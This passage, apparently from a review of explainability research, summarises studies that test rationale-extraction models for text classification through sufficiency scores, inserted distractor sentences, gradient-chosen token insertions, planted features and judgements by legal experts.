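Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, examined what sufficiency captures in human-annotated rationales. They fine-tuned four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets, with three random seeds each. If low sufficiency indicates an informative rationale, models should identify its tokens more easily and classify better after training that directs their attention to it.

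Neither prediction held up. Sufficiency was unrelated to how well models identified rationale tokens. For BERT, lower sufficiency was associated with larger gains from attention training, but the correlation of −0.49 came from only six datasets and was not significant (p = 0.33). Although high sufficiency is supposed to be a bad sign, individual texts with high sufficiency were often predicted correctly. On the dataset where BERT gained most from attention training, its accuracy was 62 points higher for the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency than for the 10% with the lowest. For ModernBERT, the corresponding difference was 1 point.

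Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency captures how the surrounding text affects the prediction, not how informative the rationale is, and rename it "contextual impact". The conclusion is reasonable, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. They measure confidence in the correct label, whereas *ERASER* uses the predicted one. A score of 0.6 therefore requires the full text to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.6, so the prediction is right. A score of −0.6 requires that probability to be at most 0.4, so with two classes the prediction is wrong.

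### "The tea looks horrible"

Other researchers keep the text nearly whole and add something that a good selector should ignore. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted one sentence at the beginning or end of each test text. Random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points. The stronger attack used wording that resembled the task but left the correct answer unchanged, such as "The tea looks horrible" added to reviews that praised a beer's appearance.

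They tested two select-then-predict models, VIB, which samples its mask, and SPECTRA, which computes one without sampling, against a BERT classifier with access to the full text. The stronger attack lowered accuracy (F1 for SQuAD) by the following number of points:

| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 12.8 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 7.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
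| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 28.1 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| Beer appearance | 34.3 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 20.2 | 34.8 | 43.2 |

Selection helped on four datasets because the selector often left out the added sentence. But when the researchers added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to hotel reviews, VIB's selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness, whatever they described. This shortcut is hard to see in ordinary hotel reviews, where such words usually describe the room.

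Overlap with the annotations barely reflected the failure. Under attack, VIB's rationale F1 on the hotel reviews fell only from 23.5 to 22.6, while its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3%. Selecting a single adjective can reverse the prediction while barely changing F1.

Training the selector on human rationales did not make the models more robust either. On MultiRC, it raised VIB's rationale F1 from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the share of cases in which the selector picked the added sentence from 35.8% to 58.7%. The accuracy lost under attack rose from 1.8 to 5.0 points. Because the supervised version started with higher accuracy, the two versions had almost equal accuracy under attack, at 63.7% and 63.6%.

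Chen, He and colleagues got better results with less effort by inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and teaching the selector to leave them out. This raised VIB's accuracy on FEVER under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its accuracy without an attack.

### Changing the rationale but not the prediction

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, reversed the aim of the attack by looking for added words that would change the rationale as much as possible while leaving the prediction unchanged. With full access to a trained model, they used its gradients to find five groups of five tokens to insert into every text in a dataset. They ran 200 tests, covering RNP, FR and three other models with different datasets, encoders and training methods.

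All the models were vulnerable. On beer appearance, RNP shifted towards punctuation or other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of the affected reviews. DR, which trains the selector and predictor at different speeds, switched to text about other aspects in 48.1% of affected reviews. Neither BERT encoders nor training on human rationales prevented such shifts.

This shows that a model can still predict correctly when it no longer selects a sensible rationale. The attack doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary reviews, because the researchers searched for the most damaging words and inserted 25 of them. Chen, He and colleagues had avoided gradient-based attacks because they expected such attacks to break every model. Zhang, Kong and colleagues also warn against ranking methods by these results, since differences in how models sample their masks affect the scores. Neither attack study tested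 MCD, MRD or N2R.

### Data with a known answer

Researchers can also modify the data so that they know the correct answer in advance, as Chang and colleagues did when they added punctuation to test INVRAT. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that they knew which features determined the label, and found deficiencies in rationales, attention and saliency maps. According to Zheng and colleagues, rationale models sometimes selected words that had no influence on the label, partly because policy gradients make training difficult.

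Such a test can establish whether a selector finds a known cause or avoids a known spurious clue, but not which features the predictor uses. In one image dataset in *AttributionLab* (2023), the label was meant to depend on objects both in the centre and at the edge, but a network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that included the central objects would match the design of the data but misdescribe the network. *AttributionLab* therefore designs the network as well as the data, though its results may not carry over to trained networks.

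### Rationales in front of a legal expert

Legal cases are a demanding test of plausibility. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.77 using the full text.

They then applied two methods, both of which explain the finished classifier afterwards. Neither selects text before the prediction. MaRC searches for a short, connected mask that is sufficient and comprehensive for the predicted class. ISR compares several ways of scoring tokens and picks the one whose rationale changes the prediction most. The faithfulness scores below are normalised so that higher is better:

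| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.25 | 0.45 | not tested |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

For the expert test, one lawyer marked the relevant facts in ten cases where the court had found a violation. A second lawyer, unfamiliar with the cases, saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. The second lawyer found many of the automatic rationales incomprehensible, with fragments such as "stated that, based". The first lawyer's passages were sufficient far more often, although they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's.

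Namazov and colleagues describe the faithfulness scores as strong. That is fair for MaRC, but ISR's sufficiency was barely better than that of random tokens. In another test, which removed the highest-ranked tokens and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC. One lawyer judged ten cases, so the study cannot measure the failure rate precisely, but it shows that explanations can score well on faithfulness and still be unusable.

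It doesn't show that the rationales were unfaithful, since the classifier may have responded to such fragments. It also provides little direct evidence about RNP or MCD, whose predictors train on selected text. It relates most closely to the complement predictor of Yu and colleagues, because MaRC takes its requirements from their work. Meeting those requirements evidently does not ensure that a lawyer can follow the resulting rationales.

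### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can establish about a criterion | A selector that passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with annotations | It selects text that people consider relevant | Adds a comma to the right sentence as a code |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | It selects text that affects this model's confidence | Picks taste remarks for a model that relies on taste |
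| Near-synonyms | Its selections are stable under small edits | Always picks the first sentence |
| Added sentences | It ignores a particular kind of distraction | Picks taste remarks but ignores tea |
| Planted features | It finds a known cause or avoids a known clue | Avoids planted punctuation but picks taste remarks |
| Expert judgement | Specialists find its rationales convincing | Infers the label from "Iran" and picks "disappointed" |

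Researchers could test causality more directly by changing the selected text and collecting new labels. For example, they could rewrite the smell remark in some reviews and the palate remark in others, then ask readers to score the smell again. If only changing the smell remark affected the scores, that remark would be a cause of the readers' labels. This would work well for datasets labelled by outside annotators. For BeerAdvocate, it would show how readers infer a score from a review, but not why the original reviewer gave that score, since the reviewer had smelled the beer.
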